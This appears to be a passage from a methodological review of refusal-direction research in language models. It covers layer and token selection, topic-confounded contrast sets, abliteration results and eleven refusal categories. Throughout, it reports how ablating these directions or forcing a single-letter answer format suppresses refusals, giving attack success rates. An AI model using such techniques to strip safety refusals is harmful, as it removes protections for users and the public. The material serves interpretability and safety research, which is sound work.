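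| Attack success | Plain ablation, order in validation only | Plain ablation, order in both | Affine edit, order in validation only | Affine edit, order in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 17% | 57% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | 55% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 5% | 53% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 38% | 78% | 11% |

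When the order affected only the selection, attack success always stayed within two points of the ordinary result, and COSMIC selected the same layer and token in 10 of 12 cases. The rate of induced refusals was less stable, differing by 24 points from the ordinary result in Llama 3.1 70B with plain ablation, although the selected layer and token were the same. The selection can't explain that gap, so some of the smaller differences between methods may also be noise.

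When the order affected the training prompts too, attack success fell in most models, steeply in Qwen 2.5 72B. Siu and colleagues still conclude that refusal remains separable in the activations when the outputs are all alike. But if a model refuses both groups of prompts, the groups can't differ in whether the model refuses, and more likely differ in whether the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along a harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse, so such a direction may pass the usual tests. A study that extracted directions this way from one model and in the ordinary way from another might be comparing harmfulness in the first with refusal in the second.

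Siu and colleagues also applied COSMIC to five weakly aligned models, which seldom refuse harmful requests. They had made three of these by ablating refusal, and the other two were community versions trained to comply. Adding the selected direction lowered attack success by 10–20% with little increase in mistaken refusals. Stronger additions gave inconsistent results, and in the edited Gemma 2 9B they raised compliance with harmful requests above its starting level. The researchers had to restrict the measuring points to the second half of the layers, to match the pattern they had seen in aligned models. Selection was therefore less automatic, and the result depends partly on the assumption that weakly aligned models resemble aligned ones.

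### What "refusal sits at layer k" refers to

In Qwen 2.5 72B, COSMIC selected layer 49 with ordinary validation prompts and layer 58 when the model was instructed to refuse all of them. Attack success after plain ablation was about 88% with the layer 49 direction and 89% with the layer 58 direction. If directions from layers this far apart remove refusal equally well, the choice of layer 49 reflects the selection rule and its prompts rather than where refusal sits in the model. Reporting every layer whose direction comes close to the best result would be more accurate.

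The reported layer is where researchers measured the direction, which doesn't directly show where the model uses it. Plain ablation makes this easy to overlook because it removes the direction at every layer, regardless of where researchers found it. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar directions because the residual stream carries information forward. If many candidates score almost the same, a small change in the prompts can determine which ranks first.

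To find where a model uses a direction, researchers have to restrict the edit to some of the layers. One of the researchers behind the original single-direction work described an informal experiment like this in a forum discussion. The researcher ablated the direction in Qwen 1.8B from a chosen layer to the end of the model, trying every starting layer. Skipping the layers before about 14 made little difference, and starting after about layer 17 had little effect. Ablating only layers 14 to 17 worked roughly as well as ablating every layer.

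This suggests that the model uses the direction in a fairly narrow band of layers, but the evidence is one unpublished test on one small model. Another participant in the discussion, working with other Qwen models, saw minimal effects from ablating one to three layers and needed seven or more to match the full edit. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that narrow edits do not generalise to newer models, and that changing only the rule for choosing layers shifted the measured reduction in refusal by up to about 70 percentage points.

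A forum post from 2026 describes another informal experiment, which a participant in a short AI safety course ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The participant tested layers one at a time and found that layer 12 gave the most effective direction, then compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful prompts.

| Ablation | Attack success | Refusal metric |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, removed at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
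| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

The experiment supports the claim that researchers can remove refusal without a direction from the "best" layer, but not the author's broader conclusion that no single layer is necessary for refusal. When the author left layer 12 alone, the other 31 layers were still edited, and the directions at layers 11 and 13 are probably close to the one at layer 12, so the model could make little use of that direction. The attack success rates are also too close to 100% to reveal a difference, but the refusal metric does differ. The model was much less likely to open with a refusal when the author removed layer 12's direction everywhere. Layer 12 may therefore be an unusually good place to measure the direction even if it is not where refusal happens.

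For this model, the informal study gave layer 12, COSMIC gave layer 10 and the token-based rule gave layer 11. These small differences need care because papers count layers differently. Siu and colleagues note that the output of layer 14 is the input of layer 15, so two papers can report different numbers for the same vector.

Some models are more sensitive to the selection rule than others. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) scores layers in vision-language models by how consistent the refusal direction is and how well it separates the two groups of prompts. Removing either part of the score made safety or usefulness worse in Molmo2, InternVL 3.5 and Gemma 3. In the Qwen models, every version of the score selected the same layer.

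### Fixed positions and templates of different lengths

Many studies always use the last token position instead of searching for the best one. *SOM Directions are Better than One* and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* both do this. *EmoRSS* (2026), which deals with mistaken refusals of emotional requests, also reads only the final input token. It selects the layer at which a simple classifier best separates requests the model refuses from those it answers.

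Using the same token position for every model is not neutral, because the last token plays a different role in different templates. Suppose one model's template adds two tokens after the request and another's adds seven. The last token of the short template follows only one other template token, while the last token of the long one follows six, and the model may already have gathered the information it uses to refuse at any of those six. Counting back five tokens from the end is worse, because in the short template that position falls within the user's request.

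The token with the relevant function can be at different positions in different models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared four models at the token marking the transition from the template to the answer. In three of them this is the token before the assistant's header, and in the fourth, a reasoning model with another chat format, it is the token that ends the prompt. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token for Qwen3 8B but the fifth-to-last for Llama 3.1 8B. Matching tokens by function is reasonable, but researchers need to say how they chose the match, since choosing freely for each model also lets them find the result they expected.

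The token position also changes how similar two unrelated directions look. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations effectively use only 9 to 15 dimensions at the handover token, compared with more than 33 at the words of a request. In three of the models, unrelated directions at the handover token could reach a cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.51 by chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.32 to a direction for moral judgement. That would be remarkable in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is within the range of chance at that token.

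A direction extracted at a token inside the request also reflects properties of the prompt itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports on a harmfulness direction extracted at the last token of the request. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained 97–99% of the variation between prompts along this direction. The direction seems to have captured how the sentence ended, probably because 84% of the harmful prompts used for extraction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. If one model's chat template is so short that a fixed token position falls inside the request, researchers could compare punctuation in one model with refusal in another.

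### What a full sweep shows

The same paper compares a fixed location with a searched one in twelve closely related models, four from each of three pretraining runs. It ablates the direction taken from layer 11 at the second-to-last token in every model, and then the direction taken from each model's own best location.

| Share of plainly harmful requests answered | Before ablation | Fixed location | Each model's own location |
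|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run 1 | 22.1–24.8% | 43.4–50.5% | 94.8–97.0% |
| Pretraining run 2 | 27.6–29.5% | 92.3–95.4% | 79.9–98.2% |
| Pretraining run 3 | 26.7–27.7% | 90.3–94.6% | 87.6–97.9% |

At the fixed location, the models from run 1 seem to have a much more robust refusal mechanism, but this difference disappears with a separate search for each model. The search isn't always better, since two models answered fewer harmful requests with their own direction than with the fixed one. Also, for five models, including all four from run 1, no candidate passed the filters until the researchers dropped the KL limit.

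The range of token positions searched also matters. These models have seven post-instruction tokens, and in eight of the twelve models the search selected the sixth- or seventh-to-last. COSMIC considers only the last five, so it could not have selected those positions.

A separate search for each model is less suitable when researchers want to compare the activations themselves. In one study, models from different pretraining runs refused somewhat different prompts, and the researchers tested whether the refusal direction accounts for this. They measured the correlation between how much further along the direction a prompt's activation lies in one model than in another and how much more often the first model refuses that prompt. They decided beforehand that a correlation of 0.5 or more would mean the direction accounts for the difference in refusals, 0.3 to 0.5 that it partly does, and less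 than 0.3 that something else does.

The same models and prompts produced three different verdicts, depending on where the correlation was measured. At the fixed location it was 0.36, and the verdict was "partly". At each model's own location it was 0.10 ("elsewhere"), probably because the paired readings now came from different tokens. The researchers then measured the correlation at all 16 layers and seven positions and found values of 0.58–0.62 at the last token from layer 11 to layer 15 ("runs through").

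A map with more than a hundred cells will contain some high values by chance. The researchers therefore chose layer 13 and the last token from the map, registered this choice, and tested it on 72 new pairs of models. The correlation was 0.575 at the new location and 0.306 at the old one. For one of the pretraining datasets, it was 0.55 at layer 13 and −0.04 at the old location. Neither of the paper's selection rules could have chosen layer 13, because the filter against late layers excludes it. The filter can still be right for its purpose, which is to find directions for editing, because the best layer for an edit need not be the best layer for explaining why two models refuse different prompts.

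Testing several layers can also distinguish between explanations that fit the results at one layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two components of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for a separate category of refusals. At layer 20, suppressing each component mainly affected its own category. That could mean the model has two independent mechanisms, or two detectors that feed a shared one. The component for harmful requests had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect from layer 20, whereas the other had a fairly steady effect from layer 9 onwards. At layer 31, suppressing the component for harmful requests also affected the other category, and the remaining refusals changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings about the danger. Researchers who tested only layer 31 could have mistaken a change in how the model words its refusals for a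 change in what it refuses.

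## Harmful and harmless prompts that differ in topic

Difference-in-means keeps whatever separates the two groups of prompts, so a refusal direction depends on the contrast set as much as on the layer and token position. Researchers usually compare harmful requests from AdvBench or a similar collection with everyday instructions from Alpaca. Young still used this kind of contrast in 2026, with the same 400 harmful and 400 Alpaca prompts for every model. Besides harmfulness, the groups differ in several ways:

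- **Topic:** harmful collections deal with weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud, while Alpaca deals mostly with everyday subjects such as cooking, travel and mathematics.
- **Wording:** alarming words are common in the harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca.
- **Format:** most AdvBench prompts are commands to write or explain something, while Alpaca mixes commands, questions and small exercises. Even the final punctuation can differ, as the study of identically trained models found.
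- **Length:** nothing in the usual procedure makes the prompts equally long.

Harmful and harmless prompts differ enough in topic that a classifier can separate them without detecting harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of several chat models to separate harmful from harmless prompts, with over 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was 84–100% accurate, and mostly above 95%.

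The team then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier that recognised harm should have labelled the new prompts harmless, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 9–25% of them, depending on the dataset. When the team rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts in a different style, the figure rose to 96–98%, so the classifier had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

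The separation also doesn't depend on safety training. Classifiers for three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse, were at least 99% accurate. However, Wang and colleagues did not ablate any directions. A classifier can rely on whichever feature separates the groups most easily, whereas a difference in means includes every feature that differs between them. Their results show that these confounds exist but not how much they contribute to a refusal direction.

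*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates the effects of harmful content and alarming words using four groups of 120 prompts. The harmless prompts with alarming words come from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous. Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170, and alarming words multiplied them by about 9. In the middle layers, the refusal direction was also more similar to the direction for harmful content (cosine similarity 0.34) than to the direction for alarming words (0.13). All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from other collections, so part of the apparent effect of harm could be an effect of AdvBench's style.

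### A worked example with a topic coordinate

Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream represents refusal and the second represents topic, from cooking (0) to computer security (4). The harmful prompts are about hacking and have a mean of (2, 4). Researchers can compare them with either of two harmless groups.

| Harmless prompts | Harmless mean | Difference $r$ | Cosine similarity to the refusal coordinate |
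|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (0, 0) | (2, 4) | 0.45 |
| Computer security | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | 1.00 |

Ablating either direction sets the refusal coordinate of the harmful mean to zero, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish the two directions. Ablating the direction from the cooking prompts also moves harmless security prompts from (0, 4) to (−1.6, 0.8), which removes most of the information about their topic. Ablating the direction from the security prompts leaves them unchanged.

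A topic difference can also make two models look too similar. Suppose a second model represents topic as the first does but represents refusal in a third coordinate. With the cooking prompts, the directions are (2, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0.8 although the refusal components are at right angles. A topic difference can also make models look too different. If both models represent refusal identically but the second is much less sensitive to topic, their directions might be (2, 4) and (2, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.65.

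The obvious remedy is to match the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts.

### Petrov's topic-matched test

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried this remedy on Qwen 3.5 2B and reported that it failed. *Abliteration* is the practitioners' name for removing refusal by editing a model's weights. Young cites the result in one sentence, saying that a topic-matched baseline yielded no functional refusal direction.

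Petrov collected 481 harmful prompts and sorted them into nine categories with the help of a language model. For each category, Petrov wrote harmless prompts on the same subject, such as defensive security and authorised penetration testing for the hacking category. The alternative to these matched prompts was a general pool of 400 Alpaca prompts.

Petrov used a more complicated extraction method than difference-in-means, subtracting the harmless mean from the activations of each harmful prompt and clustering the differences with a self-organising map. This gave several directions per layer, usually one for each category. A third version used the matched prompts and also made the directions perpendicular to one another.

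Petrov then edited one layer at a time at five strengths and gave the edited model ten harmful prompts, all of which the original model refused. A set-up counted as *functional* if any combination of layer and strength brought refusals below ten, and as *successful* if any brought them to zero.

| Harmless prompts | Layers with no refusals left | Fewest refusals out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 6 | 0 |
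| Matched by topic | 0 | 9 |
| Matched by topic, perpendicular directions | 0 | 10 |

The second set-up met Petrov's own definition of functional, because refusals fell from ten to nine at one layer. But the abstract states that topic matching produced no functional directions. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the definition sets a very low bar and one changed answer out of ten is hardly a success.

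Ten test prompts are enough to show that the Alpaca directions worked far better in this set-up, but too few to show that the matched directions did nothing, because ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate of about 72%. Petrov also tested only one small model and acknowledges that the result may not generalise. About three quarters of that model's layers use a form of attention that earlier work on refusal directions had not covered.

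### Was the signal topic, or was it too weak?

The usual refusal direction may be partly a topic direction, which would explain why it stops working when researchers remove the topic difference. Alternatively, matching the prompts by topic may have removed some of the refusal signal, or left too little of it to estimate or edit.

In Petrov's explanation, the refusal component changes behaviour and the topic component does not, but the topic component is needed to make the direction long enough for the edit to have an effect. The differences between matched prompts were about ten times shorter than those between unmatched prompts.

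This explanation depends on a detail that Petrov does not report. Directional ablation normally uses $\hat{r}$, which always has length 1, so the length of $r$ has no influence. In the worked example, the shorter vector (2, 0) removes refusal completely. Length matters only if an edit uses $r$ without normalising it:

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top}x.$$

The size of this edit grows with the square of the length of $r$, so a vector ten times shorter makes an edit a hundred times smaller. If Petrov used unnormalised vectors, the failure may be due only to their scale, and rescaling might have fixed it. If Petrov normalised them, their length can't explain the failure.

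The same applies to Petrov's explanation for the perpendicular directions, that the refusal signal was diluted across nine of them. If each has length 1, removing all nine removes everything they span, including any refusal component. Removing more directions may cause more damage but can't weaken the edit.

Another of Petrov's measurements suggests that the unmatched directions did not mostly represent topic. Petrov wrote 18 pairs of prompts, each pair on a single topic with one prompt that the model refuses and one that it answers, and compared the difference within each pair with the extracted directions. The average cosine similarity was 69% for the Alpaca directions and 60% for the perpendicular matched ones. If topic had made the Alpaca differences ten times longer, their similarity to a pure refusal signal should have been closer to 10%. This estimate is rough because Petrov doesn't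 explain how the measure combines several directions. But the two sets of directions had opposite effects even though they align about equally well with refusal, which suggests a problem with the edit more than with the choice of prompts.

The second reading is also plausible without any scaling problem. Harmless prompts about penetration testing or romantic fiction may trigger some of the model's refusal signal, and subtracting their mean then removes part of what researchers want to find. If the security prompts in the worked example had a mean of (1.5, 4), the difference would shrink from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0). Sampling error of length 1 in an unrelated direction would then reduce the difference's similarity to the refusal coordinate to 0.45, no better than with the cooking prompts. Petrov doesn't report the number of matched prompts or whether the model answered them all.

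The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either reading. A better test would normalise all directions, use equally many matched and unmatched prompts, and discard matched prompts that the model refuses. It would also ablate a pure topic direction, such as the difference between harmless security prompts and harmless cooking prompts. If the model still refused after that ablation, topic would have no effect on refusal, which Petrov claims but does not test.

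*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested whether its directions for different kinds of refusal differed only because the prompts had different subjects. A language model labelled the subject of every prompt without seeing which kind of refusal it belonged to. The most common subject, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of the prompts, and most subjects appeared under several kinds of refusal.

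The researchers then had a language model rewrite 32 prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. They extracted a new direction from the rewritten prompts and added it to Gemma 2 9B's activations. In four of six tests, the reasons the model gave for refusing shifted towards the new kind. The largest shift was from 6 to 26 of 50 answers, while the other three were increases of only 4 to 7 answers. Changing the kind of request while keeping its subject can therefore change the effect of a direction. But the harmless prompts stayed the same and did not match the other prompts by subject, so all the directions could still share a topic component.

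These uncertainties matter when researchers use different contrast sets to compare models. If one group used Petrov's matched prompts on Qwen 3.5 2B and another used Alpaca on a different model, a reader could conclude that Qwen's refusal is unusually hard to remove. Young lists contamination by the prompt sets as one reason newer models might seem to resist these edits even if they represent refusal the same way as older models.

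### Three ways to define the two groups

Instead of matching topics, researchers can change what defines the groups. Three definitions are common, and they lead to directions with different meanings.

| Definition | What the direction mainly represents | Likely confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless content | A mixture of harmfulness and, if the model refuses the harmful prompts, refusal | Topic, wording and format |
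| Refused against answered prompts | Whatever accompanies this model's refusals | The severity and topic of the prompts that it refuses |
| Harmfulness and refusal as separate contrasts | Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template | The last word of the request |

With the first definition, the labels come from the datasets, and the model's behaviour plays no part unless researchers use it to filter the prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. Whether the model refuses changes the direction only through any effect that refusing has on the activations. If a model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, the first two definitions give the same groups.

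*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the second definition. It takes prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, and subtracts the mean activation on prompts the model answered from the mean activation on prompts it refused. Because both groups come from one dataset, they probably differ less in style than AdvBench and Alpaca do. They can still differ in topic, since a model may refuse most questions about weapons and answer most questions about tax evasion.

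The study applied these directions to WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It used each question in its original form and in an open-ended form without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on the rest.

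The activations changed with the format too. For questions that Llama refused in most open-ended runs, the cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12 in the open-ended version and about 0.04 in the multiple-choice version. Ordinary harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34. Cosine similarity can also fall because the activation gains a large component in an unrelated direction, so this result alone doesn't prove that the refusal signal weakened, but the model's behaviour also suggests that it did.

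Further tests traced the effect to the instruction to reply with a single letter. Adding this instruction lowered Llama's probability of opening with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers made little difference. In Qwen, disabling heads did not bring refusals back.

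Format can suppress refusal even when the content is hazardous. If many of the harmless prompts in a contrast set require strict output formats and none of the harmful ones do, the difference between the groups will include the effect of those formats.

The comparison between the two models is less reliable because the researchers read their activations at different tokens. For Llama, they used the marker that closes the user's turn. For Qwen, they used a token after the empty reasoning block that the template inserts when reasoning is off. Qwen's similarities were close to zero in both formats, and only 67 refused questions were available for the comparison. The weaker result could come from the model, the token position or the small sample, and the researchers call it suggestive.

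### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues extracted two directions from each model. The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the request. The *refusal direction* is the difference between refused and accepted prompts at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2 7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

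Adding either direction can cause refusals, so the team designed a task in which harmfulness and refusal lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that considers a request harmful should then give an answer that sounds like agreement.

For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether the answer sounds like a refusal.

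Although the definitions of the two directions suggest different prompts, the team mostly used harmful prompts that the model refused, from AdvBench and a similar collection, and harmless prompts that it accepted for both. The directions therefore differ mainly in the token position, and the usual differences between the harmful and harmless collections could affect both. The harmless group included XSTest prompts that the model answered, which partly controls for alarming words. The "Certainly" test also makes it unlikely that the harmfulness direction reflects only how the request ends. In the study of identically trained models, a similar direction mostly reflected that.

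Mistaking the harmfulness direction for the refusal direction can produce an apparent difference between models. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B. Researchers who mistook it for the refusal direction in all three models could conclude that one direction is enough to cause refusal in Llama 3 but not in the other two. The real difference would be how strongly a judgement of harm leads to refusal.

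### The same prompts are not the same contrast

Giving every model the same prompts doesn't solve the problem, because models refuse different ones. In the WMDP study, Llama 3.1 8B refused in about 10% of its open-ended answers and Qwen3 8B in about 1% of its answers to the same questions.

One model can refuse most prompts in a fixed harmful set while another answers most of them. Suppose the refusal coordinate is 2 for refused prompts and 0 for answered prompts, the topic coordinate is 4 for all harmful prompts, and the harmless mean is (0, 0).

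| | Share of harmful prompts refused | Difference $r$ | Cosine similarity to the refusal coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | (1.8, 4) | 0.41 |
| Model B | 40% | (0.8, 4) | 0.20 |

Two models, A and B, could represent refusal in exactly the same way while B's direction contains much less of it. If an edit then worked on A and failed on B, the difference would be due more to the prompts than to the models.

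Filtering the harmful set to refused prompts restores the refusal coordinate to 2 in both models, but their directions will differ in topic if B refuses only requests about weapons while A also refuses requests about fraud and hacking. Filtering by one model's refusals and reusing the result for other models creates another problem. For some of its tests, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* selected harmful prompts that Gemma refused and also used them on Llama and Qwen. The paper acknowledges that the results for Llama and Qwen therefore do not compare each model with its own behaviour before the edit. Llama and Qwen might have answered some of these prompts even without the edit.

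Researchers could also use only prompts that every model refuses. This keeps the topics the same across models, but the set shrinks with each additional model and is likely to retain mainly the most blatant requests, on which models differ least. It is safer to extract the directions twice, once from each model's own refused prompts and once from the prompts that all the models refuse, and to report a difference between models only if it appears both times.

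## Eleven kinds of refusal and several directions

Contrast sets can also differ in the kind of refusal they provoke. A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, because it lacks necessary information, or because no text model could carry it out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, extracts a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. It compares the directions by the angles between them and by their effects on behaviour, and the two comparisons give different results.

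### Eleven directions in one model

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, with prompts from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Categories |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | General safety |
| SorryBench | Hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| CoCoNot | Safety concerns, humanising requests (which treat the model as a person), unsupported requests (such as drawing a picture), incomplete requests, indeterminate requests |
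| XSTest | Over-refusal |

Each direction is a difference in means, computed from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. All categories except XSTest's share one pool of harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

The paper gives cosine similarities for Gemma only. They range from nearly the same direction to a right angle.

| Pair of directions in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
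| Hate speech and crimes | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported | 0.80 |
| General safety and crimes | 0.73 |
| General safety and unsupported | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete | −0.06 |

Sampling noise can't explain these gaps, because directions computed from fresh sets of 32 prompts from a single category had average similarities of 0.97–0.99. A clustering algorithm put the seven safety and policy directions in one group and the humanising, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported directions in the other.

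The datasets may still have influenced the angles. CoCoNot's safety direction is more similar to CoCoNot's indeterminate direction (0.72) than to WildGuardMix's general safety direction (0.66). The general safety direction, whose two groups of prompts both come from WildGuardMix, has similarities of 0.13–0.31 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.33–0.67 for the SorryBench directions. Every SorryBench and CoCoNot direction was computed by comparing prompts from one dataset with prompts from another, so these directions may be similar partly because they capture differences in style between datasets.

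The paper describes the eleventh category as mistaken refusals, but according to its appendix, the direction was built from XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. A separate test compared harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the ordinary refusal direction, so mistaken refusals may differ from justified ones more than most of the eleven categories differ from one another.

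### Nearly the same trade-off

The researchers compared the directions' effects by adding each one to the model's activations and measuring the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate on 100 harmless ones. A useful direction would raise the refusal rate much more than the over-refusal rate.

At the strengths used in the main results, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones with each of the eleven directions. Llama and Qwen gave similar results. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones, close to its starting rates.

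The paper concludes that the directions act as one shared control. But differences between directions can't be seen when a model refuses almost everything, because any vector strong enough to cause refusal produces the same result. The appendix includes weaker settings for Gemma, which are more informative.

| Strength | Humanising: harmful refused | Humanising: harmless refused | Crimes: harmful refused | Crimes: harmless refused |
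|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 95% | 22% |
| 30 | 95% | 38% | 98% | 66% |
| 60 | 100% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The directions seem to share a trade-off between over-refusal and refusal of harmful prompts, and they differ mainly in how much strength they need. At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across all eleven, and the crimes and humanising directions look quite different. But at strength 60 the humanising direction reaches the same over-refusal as the crimes direction at strength 30, and their refusal of harmful prompts is then almost equal too.

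This is better evidence for the paper's claim than its main results, but Gemma refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at the lowest strength, which left little room for a more selective direction to stand out. The baseline is also unclear. The paper reports that both rates are 50% without steering, yet over-refusal is 20–29% at strength 10. Adding a refusal direction shouldn't make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts, so the prompts or the scoring may have differed between the two figures.

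The eleven vectors therefore point in several directions as measured by cosine similarity, but steering with any of them has roughly the same effect. A claim that refusal is or isn't universal is ambiguous without a specified measure.

### Why ablation gives a third answer

Steering and ablation can give different results for the same vector. Suppose that one coordinate controls refusal, and that a unit vector has cosine similarity $c$ to it. Adding the vector with strength $\alpha$ raises the refusal coordinate by $\alpha c$, so a poorly aligned vector still works if the strength is $1/c$ times as large. Ablation has no strength to increase. If an activation lies entirely along the refusal coordinate, ablating the vector leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of that coordinate.

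| Cosine similarity to the refusal coordinate | Strength needed for the same effect | Refusal component left after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 19% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 64% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 96% |

A direction can therefore be good at causing refusals but nearly useless for removing them. The researchers ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused prompts the model stopped refusing, and the results roughly fit that expectation.

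| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanising requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix), filtered by the model's own behaviour | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| WildGuardMix sample, filtered by the dataset's refusal labels | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| 33 prompts spread over all categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

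By this measure, Gemma's single-category directions look far less effective than Qwen's, but the two WildGuardMix rows show that the comparison is fragile. Both directions come from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset and differ mainly in how the researchers filtered the prompts. Yet in Gemma, one removed 1.8% of refusals and the other 75.8%. The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between these two directions. If it is close to the 0.98 that random samples of this dataset usually have, a small change of angle had a large effect on behaviour. If it is much lower, the filter changed the direction more than resampling does.

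The paper's main table also reports 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for the mixed direction, which the paper takes as evidence of a shared refusal core. The appendix shows that each figure is that model's best result from several recipes. Qwen's comes from the WildGuardMix sample, which isn't a mixture of categories. The other two come from the best of five samples with a recipe that favours short questions and clear refusals. The mixture that the table describes averaged 35–46%, and in Qwen its five samples ranged from 17% to 64%. Some single directions do remove most refusals, so a shared component probably exists, but mixing the categories is not a reliable way to find it.

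The component doesn't account for every refusal either. After the researchers ablated a safety direction, Gemma still refused 34–45% of prompts in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in the other seven. When the model says that it cannot see a picture, its refusal seems to depend partly on something else.

### Shared parts inside different directions

The paper's explanation relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or *latents*, from a large dictionary. Two refusal directions can point different ways but consist largely of the same latents in different proportions.

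For each of the eleven categories, the researchers ranked 16,384 latents in Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared in all eleven lists. Two random lists of this length would share about 61.

That overlap may arise only because the lists are too long. Only a small part of the dictionary is active at any one token, and the paper doesn't report how many latents were ever active at the token position it used. If only a few hundred were, most of each list would be latents tied at a score of zero, and the lists would match for that reason alone. The eleven lists together contain only about 1,200 different latents, as one would expect in that case. Comparing only the ten latents per category that the researchers used for steering would be more convincing.

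In Gemma, steering with those ten latents had effects similar to steering with the original directions, though weaker for unsupported requests. In Llama, the latents for crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones, which doesn't fit a shared trade-off. The meaning of the shared latents is also uncertain. GPT-4 labelled one of them as harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, and as requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot examples.

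### Comparing angles between models

Repeating the cosine table for Llama wouldn't show whether its categories are more or less distinct than Gemma's, because the numbers wouldn't be comparable even with an identical calculation. Unrelated directions reach different similarities by chance in different models and at different tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson's estimates showed. The more basic problem is that stretching a model's activation space changes cosine similarities, even if nothing else changes.

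Suppose that model A has two refusal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are at right angles. Model B is the same except that it stores the first coordinate at three times the size, and its later layers divide that coordinate by three before using it. The two models give identical answers to every prompt. But B's directions are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their similarity is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.8.$$

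One would conclude that A has two kinds of refusal and B has one.

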